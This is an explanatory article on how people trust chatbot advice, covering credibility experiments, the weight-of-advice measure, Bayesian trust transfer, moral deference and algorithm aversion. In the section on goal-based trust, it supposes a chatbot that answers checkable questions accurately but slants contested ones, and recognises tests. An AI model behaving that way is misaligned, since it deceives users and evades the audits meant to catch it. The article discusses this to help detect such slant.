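# Trust in AI advisors: source credibility and whether trust carries over from facts to values

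## What trust, credibility and reliance mean, and how they are measured

Many people now get advice from chatbots built on large language models, on subjects as different as grammar and grief. Psychologists and computer scientists study how far people believe this advice, how far they act on it, and which features of the advisor influence them.

Suppose a shopkeeper's spreadsheet adds up a column wrongly. A chatbot gives her a corrected formula, and the total now matches her till receipts. Two more of its formulas also work. Then, a few weeks before an election, she asks it which party to vote for, and it recommends one and explains why. She has good evidence that it can write formulas but no comparable way to check its advice on the election. Does its help with the spreadsheet make her more likely to follow that advice, and should it?

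The spreadsheet problem is a checkable question, meaning that the user can verify the answer soon after getting the advice. The vote is a contested question, a moral or political one on which informed people disagree and which has no agreed way to check the answer. Many real requests mix the two. For example, anyone can look up whether a party has promised to raise a sales tax, but not whether the tax would be fair, and a chatbot may answer both in one paragraph.

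Users can find out that an advisor is bad by checking its answers, but contested questions have no correct answers to check against. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Participants learned to discount a chatbot that was always wrong, but only when the experimenters showed them the correct answers.

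### Trust, reliance and their neighbours

Trust is the willingness to depend on an advisor whose errors or motives could cause harm. The idea comes from the study of organisations, where Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They distinguished trust from predictability. For example, an employee can predict that a boss will punish anyone who brings bad news, and so not trust the boss with it. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaire ratings.

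Reliance is the behaviour of acting on advice or changing an answer because of it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily show how well people rely on it. A person may rate a system highly because it agrees with them, or distrust it but have to use it anyway. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students complained of AI's invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less, partly because of social barriers.

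Trust can also rise without any visible effect on behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants divided a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisors, a large difference. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. One likely reason is that the advisors who suggested an amount suggested nearly the same one, about £36 in both groups, so trusting the chatbot more would have made little difference to the donation. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence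 for the broader claim that trust never affects behaviour.

Source credibility is how expert and well-intentioned a person believes a source to be. A person can believe a source is credible and still not trust it. A shopkeeper may think a chatbot is knowledgeable and honest about pensions but refuse to let it choose hers, because a mistake would ruin her. People can also rely on a source with little belief in its credibility. A hiker lost in fog may follow a stranger downhill without believing anything in particular about the stranger's expertise.

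Deference means adopting a view because the advisor holds it. The shopkeeper defers if she picks a party because the chatbot named it. If she changes her vote because the chatbot's argument about bus fares convinces her, she relies on the advice without deferring. She could also defer without relying on the advice, by adopting the chatbot's opinion but then not voting.

Trust transfer is a change in trust or reliance in one domain caused by experience with the advisor in another. Someone who read admiring articles about chatbots before using one may trust them on both formulas and politics, but this is not transfer, because the trust in one domain did not come from experience in the other. To detect transfer, researchers have to compare people who had a good experience with the advisor in one domain with similar people who did not. Transfer can also lower trust, as when a botched formula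 makes a user doubt the advisor's political advice.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues divided trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a specific domain. Benevolence is how much the trusted party wants to do good for the person trusting them, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person trusting them finds acceptable, so consistently pursuing profit at all costs is not enough to give a firm integrity.

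Their example is a junior employee looking for a mentor. A manager who knows the profession and the company has the ability to help, but may not use it. A manager known for integrity may lack that knowledge. A manager with both may feel no attachment to the employee, who would then be unwise to admit a mistake to them. Goodwill alone isn't enough either, because a kind but ignorant mentor can ruin a career. The three qualities can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one of them can undermine trust.

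The model's treatment of ability is the important part for the shopkeeper. Mayer and colleagues write that "trust is domain specific". People may trust an employee with great technical skill to do analytic tasks but not to make a first call to an important customer. Similarly, three working formulas are evidence that the chatbot is good with spreadsheets, but much weaker evidence that it, or the company that trained it, shares the shopkeeper's aims. Competence-based trust is trust in an advisor's ability, and goal-based trust is trust that the advisor wants what the user wants and reports honestly.

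The model describes two parties inside an organisation, and its definition of trust assumes that the trusted party seems to act with a will of its own. Measuring trust in a chatbot may not require settling whether it has intentions, because the ratings concern how users perceive the advisor. Those perceptions can rest on poor evidence. In the donation experiment, participants who felt that their advisor agreed with and reassured them also rated that advisor as less manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both chatbots and humans. The correlation doesn't establish which perception influenced the other, but participants may well have mistaken agreement for goodwill.

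### The founding experiment on credibility

In the classic test of source credibility, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951), Yale students read identical articles attributed to different sources. The articles covered four topics: the sale of antihistamines without prescription, the feasibility of an atomic submarine, blame for a steel shortage, and the future of cinemas. Each topic had a version for and a version against, and each version appeared under either a source the students respected or one they did not. The submarine articles were credited to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% rated trustworthy.

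The students filled in an opinion survey five days before the reading, with the key questions scattered among unrelated ones. A guest lecturer then handed out booklets of four articles, two from trusted sources and two from distrusted ones. The students answered a questionnaire immediately after reading and, without warning, an identical one four weeks later. The opinion questions did not mention the sources, so students could not simply endorse or reject a famous name.

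The share of opinions that moved towards the article's position, minus the share that moved away, was 23.0% when students trusted the source and 6.6% when they distrusted it. In both cases they learned about 3.3 of four facts. They took in what *Pravda* printed about the submarine but did not believe it. Four weeks later, agreement with trusted sources had fallen and agreement with distrusted ones had risen, so the two were almost level. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the rise, known as the sleeper effect, happens because people remember the content but stop connecting it with its source.

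The main analysis used data from 61 students, and the effect varied by topic. On the submarine question it was 36% for Oppenheimer and 0% for *Pravda*, but on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. The study also had no neutral source for comparison, so the gap may come more from distrust of the less credible sources than from trust in the more credible ones. The design doesn't resolve the shopkeeper's problem either, because Oppenheimer both knew more physics than *Pravda* and had less motive to mislead Americans, and we can't tell from the result which difference the students were responding to.

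### The judge-advisor experiment

Hovland and Weiss recorded whether opinions changed. To measure how much advice changes an answer, psychologists mostly use a design that goes back to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995).

1. A participant, the "judge", answers a question alone, for example by estimating how many people work at a firm.
2. The experimenter shows the judge an answer from an advisor.
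3. The judge gives a final answer, and may keep the first one, adopt the advice or settle anywhere else.
4. The experimenter compares the two answers.

To test whether the source of advice matters, a researcher can give everyone the same advice and change only the description of the advisor. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how researchers extended this design to AI advisors, with a surge of studies around 2020.

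When the answers are numbers, the usual result is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the judge travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the judge first guesses 40, the advisor says 60, and the judge settles on 50, the weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 10 / 20 = 0.5. A judge who stays at 40 scores 0, and one who moves to 60 scores 1. Averaging the two estimates, which gives a weight of 0.5, is the best policy if judge and advisor are equally accurate and their errors are independent. Judges usually give human advisors less weight than that, a habit psychologists call egocentric discounting.

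The ratio can fall outside the range of 0 to 1, or be undefined. A judge who reacts against the advice and drops to 35 scores −0.25. If the first guess was 59, the advice 60 and the final answer 62, the weight is 3, although the answer barely changed. If the first guess equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. Researchers therefore trim the data. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an experiment on forecasting, excluded cases where the first guess and the advice were less than five units apart, and set ratios below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. The weight of advice was then 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. The same paper also fitted one weight to all the rounds pooled, which gave 0.55 for both. Such figures are best compared within a study. Setting negative values to zero also hides every judge who moved away from the advice, which may be tolerable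 for forecasts but would be a serious loss in politics. An average can mislead too, since 0.4 may mean that everyone moved two-fifths of the way to the advice, or that two people in five adopted it outright and the rest didn't move.

For questions with a few fixed options, researchers measure reliance by counting decisions. The switch fraction is the share of decisions in which people change their first answer after seeing the advice. The agreement fraction is the share in which the final answer matches the advice. It is easier to collect but harder to interpret, because it includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer without the advice.

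None of these numbers measures whether people were right to move toward the advice. To measure that, researchers count how often people accept wrong advice (over-reliance) and reject right advice (under-reliance). Stricter versions count only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice, because only then did the person have to tell good advice from bad. All these measures require a correct answer to score against.

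### Measures for moral and political questions

Weight of advice usually cannot be calculated for a moral question, such as whether a woman should report a colleague who pads his expenses. Advice like "Talk to him first, and report it if he carries on" is not a number, so the formula has no denominator. An experimenter could have the advisor rate the padding as 70 out of 100 for wrongness, but few people receive moral advice in that form. The benchmark of 0.5 does not apply either. Averaging two estimates helps because their errors partly cancel, but nobody can say what the errors are when there is no agreed true value. Over-reliance and under-reliance lose their meaning for the same reason.

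The most common replacement is change on an opinion scale. Participants rate how strongly they agree with a claim, read or discuss the advice, and then rate the claim again. Someone who goes from 30 to 45 on a 100-point scale has moved 15 points, and a control group that gets no advice shows how much answers change without it. The measure is useful but crude. A person who begins at 95 has little room to move up, and someone who answers the same question twice in ten minutes may guess what the experimenter hopes to see. Hovland and Weiss tried to prevent such guessing with their five-day gap and disguised survey.

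Researchers can also record which advisor people choose and how much they would let it do. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 participants with a questionnaire and showed them three chatbots' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. One chatbot recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same decision for reasons that did not reflect the participant's values. The third argued from the participant's values to the opposite decision, and participants chose it most often for advice, in 40% of selections. However, Park and colleagues inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire, so a participant may have agreed with the supposedly opposite one.

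The delegation results are easier to interpret. When participants considered using the same chatbots for new tasks, 12% wanted none of them if the chatbot would only be consulted, compared with 38% if it would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, so the answers measure stated willingness, which is closer to trust than to reliance. Still, participants would have seemed much more trusting in a study that asked only about consultation than in one that asked only about delegation.

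### Halos, reasons and cues

The halo effect is the tendency of one good impression to raise a person's judgement of other, unrelated qualities. The 1951 experiment found something similar. Among students who already agreed with an article, 71.7% thought the facts justified its conclusion when it appeared under a trusted name, compared with 51.2% when the same words appeared under a distrusted one. Ratings of fairness mostly followed the same pattern. A halo effect might carry trust from spreadsheets to elections. The shopkeeper may instead reason, soundly or not, that an advisor so careful with formulas will be careful with party manifestos too. A rise in reliance alone does not show whether a halo effect or this reasoning produced it.

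Chaiken (1980) drew a related distinction between being persuaded by processing a message's content in detail and being persuaded by simple rules, such as "experts are usually right." *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) applies this distinction to chatbots. When a physicist teaches us that there are more than four phases of matter, we believe it because the physicist seems to know, and few of us could check. When a friend points out that a downhill mountain bike is a poor choice for a flat, paved five-mile commute, we can see why for ourselves, so it matters little whether we consider the friend a good judge of bicycles. Most real persuasion involves both processes.

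Deferring to the physicist is sensible, but many philosophers find moral deference more troubling. Landes and colleagues share the worry: someone who believes that eating meat is wrong solely because a priest or a professor said so has a verdict without the understanding that should go with it. They look for two signs of deference: the same advice persuades more when people think better of the advisor, and a bare recommendation persuades as well as one with reasons. Neither sign is conclusive, since readers given a bare recommendation may supply their own reasons.

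Landes and colleagues also argue that good reasons can rationally persuade us even when they come from a source we distrust. This holds for the bicycle, because the buyer already knows the route to work, but less well for the election. If the chatbot's case for a party depends on what happened to hospital waiting times, the shopkeeper can weigh the argument herself, but she has to trust the chatbot for the figures unless she looks them up.

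## When trust earned on one kind of question should carry over to another

The chatbot's working formulas may be evidence of general ability, which would give the shopkeeper some reason to trust its hospital figures. A student with high marks in chemistry is more likely than average to do well in physics, so an employer who knew nothing else about the student should take the chemistry marks into account. If a chatbot's skills are correlated in a similar way, some transfer of trust is reasonable, and we can use probability theory to calculate how much.

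### How far a good record should raise expectations elsewhere

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the shopkeeper begins by expecting the chatbot to get 60% of spreadsheet questions right. She holds that expectation about as firmly as if she had already watched it answer ten questions and get six right. Statisticians write such a belief as a Beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4, a curve over all the success rates the chatbot might have. Its mean is 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.6. Updating the curve is a matter of counting: each right answer adds one to the first parameter and each wrong answer adds one to the second. After ten right answers in a row,

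expected success rate = (6 + 10) / (6 + 10 + 4) = 16 / 20 = 0.8

Her expectation for the next spreadsheet question has risen by 20 points. It is still well below 1 because the ten answers count no more than her initial belief.

Next she asks the chatbot to explain a clause in her shop's lease, a task for which her initial expectation was also 0.6. If the carry-over between the two tasks is 0.3, she should raise this expectation by 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, to 0.66. The correct carry-over depends on how closely the two skills go together across all the advisors she might have been dealing with. If both skills vary equally widely and the average level of one rises linearly with the other, the carry-over equals the correlation between them. People may apply a larger or smaller carry-over than the correct one, and experimenters can measure this.

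A hundred right answers about spreadsheets would raise the spreadsheet expectation to 0.96 but the lease expectation only to 0.71, and no number of them could raise the lease expectation above 0.72. Five right answers about leases, starting from the same 0.6, would raise it to 0.73. At least when the carry-over is this low, a few right answers in one domain can therefore justify more trust there than any number of right answers in another.

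A wrong answer also changes the shopkeeper's expectation more than a right one, because she was expecting right answers. One right answer about spreadsheets raises her expectation from 0.6 to 0.64, while one wrong answer lowers it to 0.55. Ten wrong answers in a row would lower it to 0.3 and reduce her expectation for the lease by 9 points.

### Experts outside their own field

Research on human experts suggests that trust should carry over only a little between very different tasks. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, discusses people who are competent in one field but confidently judge questions in another where they are not. The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel prizes in chemistry and peace, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When studies found no such effects, he accused the medical establishment of fraud.

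According to Ballantyne, an expert needs enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Experts who trespass on other fields often defend themselves by saying that their skills carry over, so Ballantyne turns to psychological research on the transfer of learning. In one experiment, schoolboys in Cincinnati fired a BB gun at an underwater target. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted in fewer shots than boys who had not. Those two tasks were very similar, and skills often fail to transfer between less similar ones. Children in Brazil who could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not do similar sums on paper at school. People can also apply a skill where it does not belong. In another study, about three-quarters of pupils who were told that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats gave a number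 when asked the captain's age.

The result that most closely resembles partial carry-over comes from a study of how people interpret conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, in the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, followed by historians of other subjects and then high-school students. Training in a neighbouring field helped, though less than training in the field itself. Ballantyne concludes that a good record in one field cannot substitute for a good record in another. For example, a classical pianist who claims to play bebop without having studied jazz should demonstrate it by playing some.

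Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they think that to be justified in trespassing on another field, an outsider also needs a good sense of how and to whom to defer.

All this concerns people, and the idea of trespassing fits a chatbot less well because a chatbot has no obvious home field. Its training text may cover leases and hospital statistics as well as spreadsheets, so it may be less short of evidence than Pauling was. But we shouldn't assume that its skills are related to each other as a person's are. Ballantyne's point about "hybridized questions" applies either way. These are questions that need evidence or skills from several fields, such as what caused the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, which draws on geology, climatology and other sciences. The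 shopkeeper's vote is also a hybridized question because it involves tax law, health statistics and economics, and a good record on one of these is weak support for trusting an advisor on the rest.

The makers of vitamin C tablets also financed Pauling's campaign, and they made fortunes selling supplements. Whether or not the money affected Pauling's judgement, a patient had to consider interests as well as skill.

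### Why a perfect record can leave doubts about goals

Competence-based trust and goal-based trust respond to different evidence, and a second example shows how much the two can diverge. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the shopkeeper thinks her chatbot must be one of three types: honest everywhere, accurate wherever users can check it but slanted elsewhere, or guessing with an even chance of being right each time. She checks ten answers, and all ten are correct.

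| Type of advisor | Probability before | Chance of ten right answers | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest everywhere | 0.70 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Accurate where checked, slanted elsewhere | 0.20 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Guessing at even odds | 0.10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.0001 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the evidence and divides the result by the sum of the three products. The probability of the guesser is now close to zero. The ratio of honest to slanted started at 0.70 to 0.20, or 3.5 to 1, and has not changed. It would be the same after a thousand correct answers, because both types were certain to give them.

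The shopkeeper has some reason to trust the chatbot more about the election, because the probability that it is honest there has risen from 0.70 to 0.78. The whole rise comes from ruling out the possibility that the chatbot is a guesser, and the probability can't rise any further that way. Ruling this out has also raised the probability that the chatbot is slanted.

A chatbot's answers can be slanted without any plot to mislead users. A company might instruct its chatbot to favour the company's own services, or the people who rated the chatbot's answers in training might have shared a political outlook. Honesty also doesn't make an answer to a contested question right. An honest advisor may weigh fairness against growth quite differently from the shopkeeper, so goal-based trust includes believing that the advisor shares the user's goals.

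Right answers to checkable questions leave the ratio at 3.5 to 1 only if honest and slanted advisors do equally well on those questions. If a slanted advisor also shades 5% of its checkable answers, while an honest one makes no mistakes, ten right answers raise the ratio to about 5.8 to 1, and fifty raise it to about 45 to 1. But if the honest advisor makes innocent mistakes 5% of the time, and a company has tuned the slanted one to be flawless wherever users can check, then after fifty perfect answers the slanted type is nearly four times as probable as the honest one. So a long perfect record can favour either type, depending on how a slanted advisor would behave on questions users can check.

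The example also assumes that a slanted advisor distorts only the answers that users don't check, which gives the shopkeeper a way to test for slant. To learn about the chatbot's goals, she needs questions that an honest advisor and a slanted one would answer differently. The best candidates are facts that she could check but normally wouldn't, such as the hospital waiting times. If a slanted advisor would distort such a figure half the time and an honest one never would, each figure that she looks up and finds correct doubles the odds that the chatbot is honest, and four correct figures raise them to 56 to 1. She could also describe a policy twice, swapping the parties' names, and see whether the chatbot's verdict changes. Outside auditors could run these tests on a larger scale, preferably with questions that the system can't recognise as tests.

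Evidence about goals may also carry over from contested questions to factual ones. *Disagreement Spillovers* (Bonomi, 2026) describes a benchmark in which listeners treat a speaker's moral stance as a sign of competence or of shared interests. Such listeners should find economic advice more convincing from someone who agrees with them about abortion and less convincing from someone who disagrees. In Bonomi's experiments, disagreement made the advice less convincing, but agreement did not make it more convincing. The inference to shared interests is easier to defend than the inference to competence, because agreement about abortion is a sign of good judgement only to a listener who is already sure of being right about abortion. If a chatbot adjusts its opinions to suit whoever is asking, its agreement is not evidence of competence or of shared interests.

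### Whether intelligence brings good goals

If able advisors were mostly honest and mediocre ones mostly slanted, each right answer would be a little evidence of honesty, and the shopkeeper could learn something about the chatbot's goals from its formulas. According to the orthogonality thesis, a claim from the AI safety literature, intelligence doesn't guarantee honesty. Stuart Armstrong writes that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", excepting only goals that are too complex for the agent to have or that refer to the agent's own intelligence.

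Myers and Everett's *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* explains the reasoning behind the thesis. Intelligence here means skill at modelling the world, making predictions and choosing effective means to an end, and that skill does not determine what the end is. Armstrong illustrates this by asking how good a chess program would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. The argument draws on David Hume's observation that no set of statements about how things are entails a statement about how they ought to be.

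Some moral realists, who hold that moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinion, reply that a more intelligent agent is better at discovering facts, including moral ones. They add that a rational agent who recognises a moral reason is motivated by it, as Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau have argued. Socrates similarly held that nobody knowingly does wrong. Alan Gewirth also argued from rationality to morality, but on the grounds that agents who claim rights for themselves must, to be consistent, respect the rights of others.

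The argument depends mostly on its second step. A swindler seems able to know that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. A realist can answer that the swindler doesn't fully grasp the wrongness, or isn't fully rational. But rationality in this sense requires much more than cleverness, and skill with spreadsheets is poor evidence of it. Even if the realists are right, the shopkeeper learns little about the chatbot's goals from its formulas.

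Ability and good conduct can still be related in practice, even if the thesis is true. Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that the more capable AI systems now in use also tend to match human moral intuitions better. They credit this largely to deliberate work by developers, including training on human ratings and tests in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Someone who trusts a chatbot's morals because it is clever may therefore be roughly right for the wrong reason, and will be wrong when a developer releases a clever model without that work. As the three-type example illustrates, a model can also match human intuitions on the dilemmas in a test and still be slanted on questions that nobody tests.

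### Taking a moral view on someone else's word

If there are moral facts and some minds are better than others at finding them, it is hard to see why deferring to someone on a moral question should seem odder than deferring to a physicist on physics. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), the philosopher Sarah McGrath treats the apparent oddness of moral deference as a difficulty for moral realists.

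In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, McGrath described how odd moral deference can seem. A driver who turns left because his wife has the better sense of direction seems sensible. It seems odd, though, for a man who can see nothing wrong with eating meat to call himself a vegetarian because his wife told him it is immoral. McGrath calls the second case pure moral deference, because the couple share all the relevant facts and he is relying only on her moral judgement. Deference is impure when someone defers only because the advisor knows more of the facts. For example, a student who accepts a history lecturer's view of which Nazi was the worst is relying on the lecturer's knowledge of the crimes. The shopkeeper's deference would also be impure if she took the chatbot's view of a party only because it had the hospital figures.

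In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) argues in five steps that pure deference falls short even when the advisor is right and the listener gains knowledge from it.

1. A morally worthy action is a right action done for the reasons that make it right.
2. To act for those reasons, a person has to understand why the action is right.
3. That understanding is a set of abilities: following an explanation and giving one, drawing the right conclusion from the reasons, and doing the same in similar cases.
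4. A bare verdict doesn't pass on these abilities, just as a description of cycling doesn't teach anyone to ride.
5. So it is a moral ideal to reach moral judgements through one's own understanding, even at the cost of some knowledge.

In an example Hills adapts from Kant, a trader gives customers the right change only because someone said that doing so was right. The trader may mean well, but is not acting on the reasons for being honest. Hills considers this kind of deference usually less than ideal but not always unacceptable, and makes exceptions for children and for adults who have good grounds to distrust their own judgement.

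Sliwa (*In defense of moral testimony*, 2012) sees no special problem with moral testimony and objects to the last two steps. Advisors can give reasons along with verdicts. Someone who is told that a plan is cruel may come to see both that it is wrong and why. If a verdict does leave the listener without understanding, refusing to listen wouldn't have provided any. In one of Sliwa's examples, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. They would benefit if the answer were yes, so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust, since thinking harder might only help them rationalize the answer they want. For Sliwa, asking because one wants to do the right thing can itself be morally worthy.

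This seems persuasive for a single decision. Hills's case is stronger against a habit of deferring, because abilities grow with practice and someone who asks for every verdict gets no practice. The two sides also disagree about what moral understanding is. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that it is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list of abilities cannot account for the importance of first-hand experience.

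McGrath's own explanation for the oddness is a lack of evidence. To defer sensibly, a person needs some reason to think that the advisor judges better than they do. Anyone can compare two weather forecasters by looking outside, or two cobblers by wearing their shoes. But when Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, disagree on a moral question, a layperson can judge between them only by using the same moral judgement that was in doubt. Pierson and Gibert pointed out that people with poor moral judgement will therefore tend to choose advisors who share their faults, whereas someone with no sense of direction can still find out who navigates well.

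McGrath sees this as a practical obstacle to deference and doesn't conclude that moral experts can't exist. Experts would be easier to identify if all moral theorists had a breakthrough and came to agree. Some evidence of who the experts are may already exist, since many people think life tends to go worse under immoral policies.

Sliwa replies that if the lack of an independent check were a reason not to rely on other people's moral judgement, it would equally be a reason not to rely on our own, which we can't independently check either. We also believe what others say they saw, although we can test their eyesight only by using our own senses, and we accept their mathematics on similar terms. A listener needs only a reason to think the speaker is reliable on this question, such as the speaker's good judgement in the past or experience of similar cases.

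The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because two mathematicians who distrust each other can usually agree on what would count as a proof, while Singer and Korsgaard have no comparable shared standard. The claim that advisor and listener are on a par also assumes the advisor's goodwill, as in the wedding example, where the advisor is a trusted friend. Unlike the shopkeeper's own judgement, which may favour her interests, a biased advisor's judgement favours somebody else's.

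The dispute over moral testimony matters less on contested questions, because Sliwa, who defends such testimony, also rejects deference there. In an example from Hills, Eleanor comes to believe that eating meat is wrong because a normally reliable friend says so. Other friends, just as reliable, would have told her the opposite. Sliwa compares her to the owner of a disputed Monet, who can't settle whether it is genuine by picking one expert to believe when the experts disagree. By the same reasoning, the shopkeeper should not choose a party just because the chatbot named it.

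*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation, that moral deference looks suspicious because deferring to an equal does. Hills doubts that worries about reliability can be the whole explanation, since people who refuse to defer often think it important to work the matter out for themselves, however good the advisor.

Landes and colleagues think that deferring to a language model is worse than deferring to a person, because the model's advice comes from statistical patterns in language and not from a concern for truth. That doesn't settle the matter by itself. A barometer has no concern for truth either, and sailors rely on it because they can compare its readings with the weather that follows. The objection is stronger on questions where people can't make such a comparison, because they then have little to go on except the advisor's honesty and goodwill.

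## Experiments comparing advice from people and from algorithms

Most experiments on advice from machines have used questions where an outcome eventually shows who was right. "Algorithm" in these experiments often means a formula that turns a few facts into a forecast. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) recount in *Algorithm Aversion* that the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies in 1954, on matters such as parole violations and academic performance, and found that formulas did better than people. A later analysis of 136 studies found that formulas outperformed people by 10% on average. Experts met Meehl's findings with disbelief, and many researchers came to assume that people dislike taking advice from formulas. Two sets of experiments, published in 2015 and 2019, seemed to reach opposite conclusions about whether they do.

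### Abandoning a formula after seeing its errors

Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people are quicker to give up on a forecasting formula than on their own judgment when both make the same mistake. For example, a driver who picks a slow route usually thinks little of it, but may stop using a satnav that picks one.

In their first study, 361 participants played admissions officers at a business school. They saw eight facts about each of a number of real former students, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast the student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. One group of participants made 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another group saw the model's 15 forecasts and the true results, a third group did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts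 or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

The model's errors were large, but smaller than the participants'. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the outcomes, compared with 0.16 for human forecasts. Betting on the model would have earned $1.78 on average, rather than $1.38 for betting on the human forecasts. But participants who had seen the model's forecasts chose it much less often than those who had not. The same thing happened when participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, although their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also happened when they chose between the model and another participant. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues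 call this algorithm aversion, which they define as relying less on an algorithm than on a person who gives advice of equal or lower quality.

They attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In the largest study, which used the airline task with 1,036 participants, seeing the model perform lowered average confidence in it from about 3.7 to 3.35 on a five-point scale. Participants' confidence in themselves barely changed after they made their own forecasts and saw the results.

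High expectations may account for part of the difference. Participants with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17. The model actually got 6 right and the participants got 2. Those who had seen the relevant results expected about half as many, 15 for the model and 8 for themselves. But participants who saw both sets of forecasts also overestimated the model's average error, putting it at 6.5 ranks when it was 4.4, while their estimate of their own, 8.3, was almost perfect.

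Preferring the human could be sensible if the human were likely to improve. Participants in the later studies rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes, and a fixed formula does not learn. But the experimenters gave no feedback during the forecasts that counted for money, so neither the human nor the model could learn from mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that people might keep using a model despite its errors if it were many times more accurate than a human.

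### Identical advice under two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used the judge-advisor design and gave everyone the same advice, attributed either to an algorithm or to people. Both descriptions were true, because the advice was an average of earlier participants' estimates, and averaging is a simple algorithm. In the first experiment, participants guessed the weight of a 164-pound man from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again.

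| Task | Participants | Human source named | Weight of advice, "algorithm" | Weight of advice, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a man in a photograph | 202 | Average of past participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Next week's chart position of a song | 215 | 275 other participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much someone would like a possible date | 286 | 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Weight of the same man, repeated | 102 | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |

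In all four experiments, participants gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues call this algorithm appreciation. They also asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected participants to give more weight to advice from people, by about the same margin.

The labels probably conveyed more than whether the advisor was human. Someone told that "an algorithm" produced a figure may reasonably assume it used a lot of data, whereas one anonymous participant is just another person guessing. In a further experiment that made this difference explicit, 671 people were told that the advice came either from an algorithm using 314 people's estimates or from one person chosen at random from those 314. Participants gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34 and the person 0.24. The best weight for one person's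 guess would have been about 0.5, and Logg and colleagues put the best weight for the algorithm at 1, so participants relied on the algorithm more than on the person but still much less than they should have.

Seventy national security professionals with forecasting experience heavily discounted advice from both people and algorithms when they forecast events such as whether Britain would start the formal process of leaving the European Union by July 2017. With algorithmic advice, their forecasts were less accurate than those of 301 members of the public, who relied on it more.

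### Why the two findings are compatible

The two sets of experiments differ mainly in what participants had seen. Logg and colleagues gave people no information about the algorithm's past accuracy. In the 2015 studies, participants without such information either preferred the model or were about evenly split, so the findings agree where the conditions match. Aversion appeared after people watched the model make errors.

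People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whether the alternative is their own judgement or someone else's. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, without any feedback, and let people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. People chose the algorithm over another participant 88% of the time, but over themselves only 66% of the time. Both groups had nearly the same confidence in the algorithm, but people had more confidence in themselves than in a stranger. This can't fully explain the 2015 result, because seeing the model's errors also made people less willing to use it when the alternative was someone else's forecasts.

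The task may matter too. Logg and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people relied on friends more than on recommendation software for books, films and jokes. Their own experiments on songs and dating, which appear to show the opposite, asked participants to predict other people's tastes, a question with a right answer. In another earlier study, people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation of an operation more often than a computer's. But a doctor is an expert, while participants in the photograph experiment were deciding how far to believe people no better than themselves at guessing weights.

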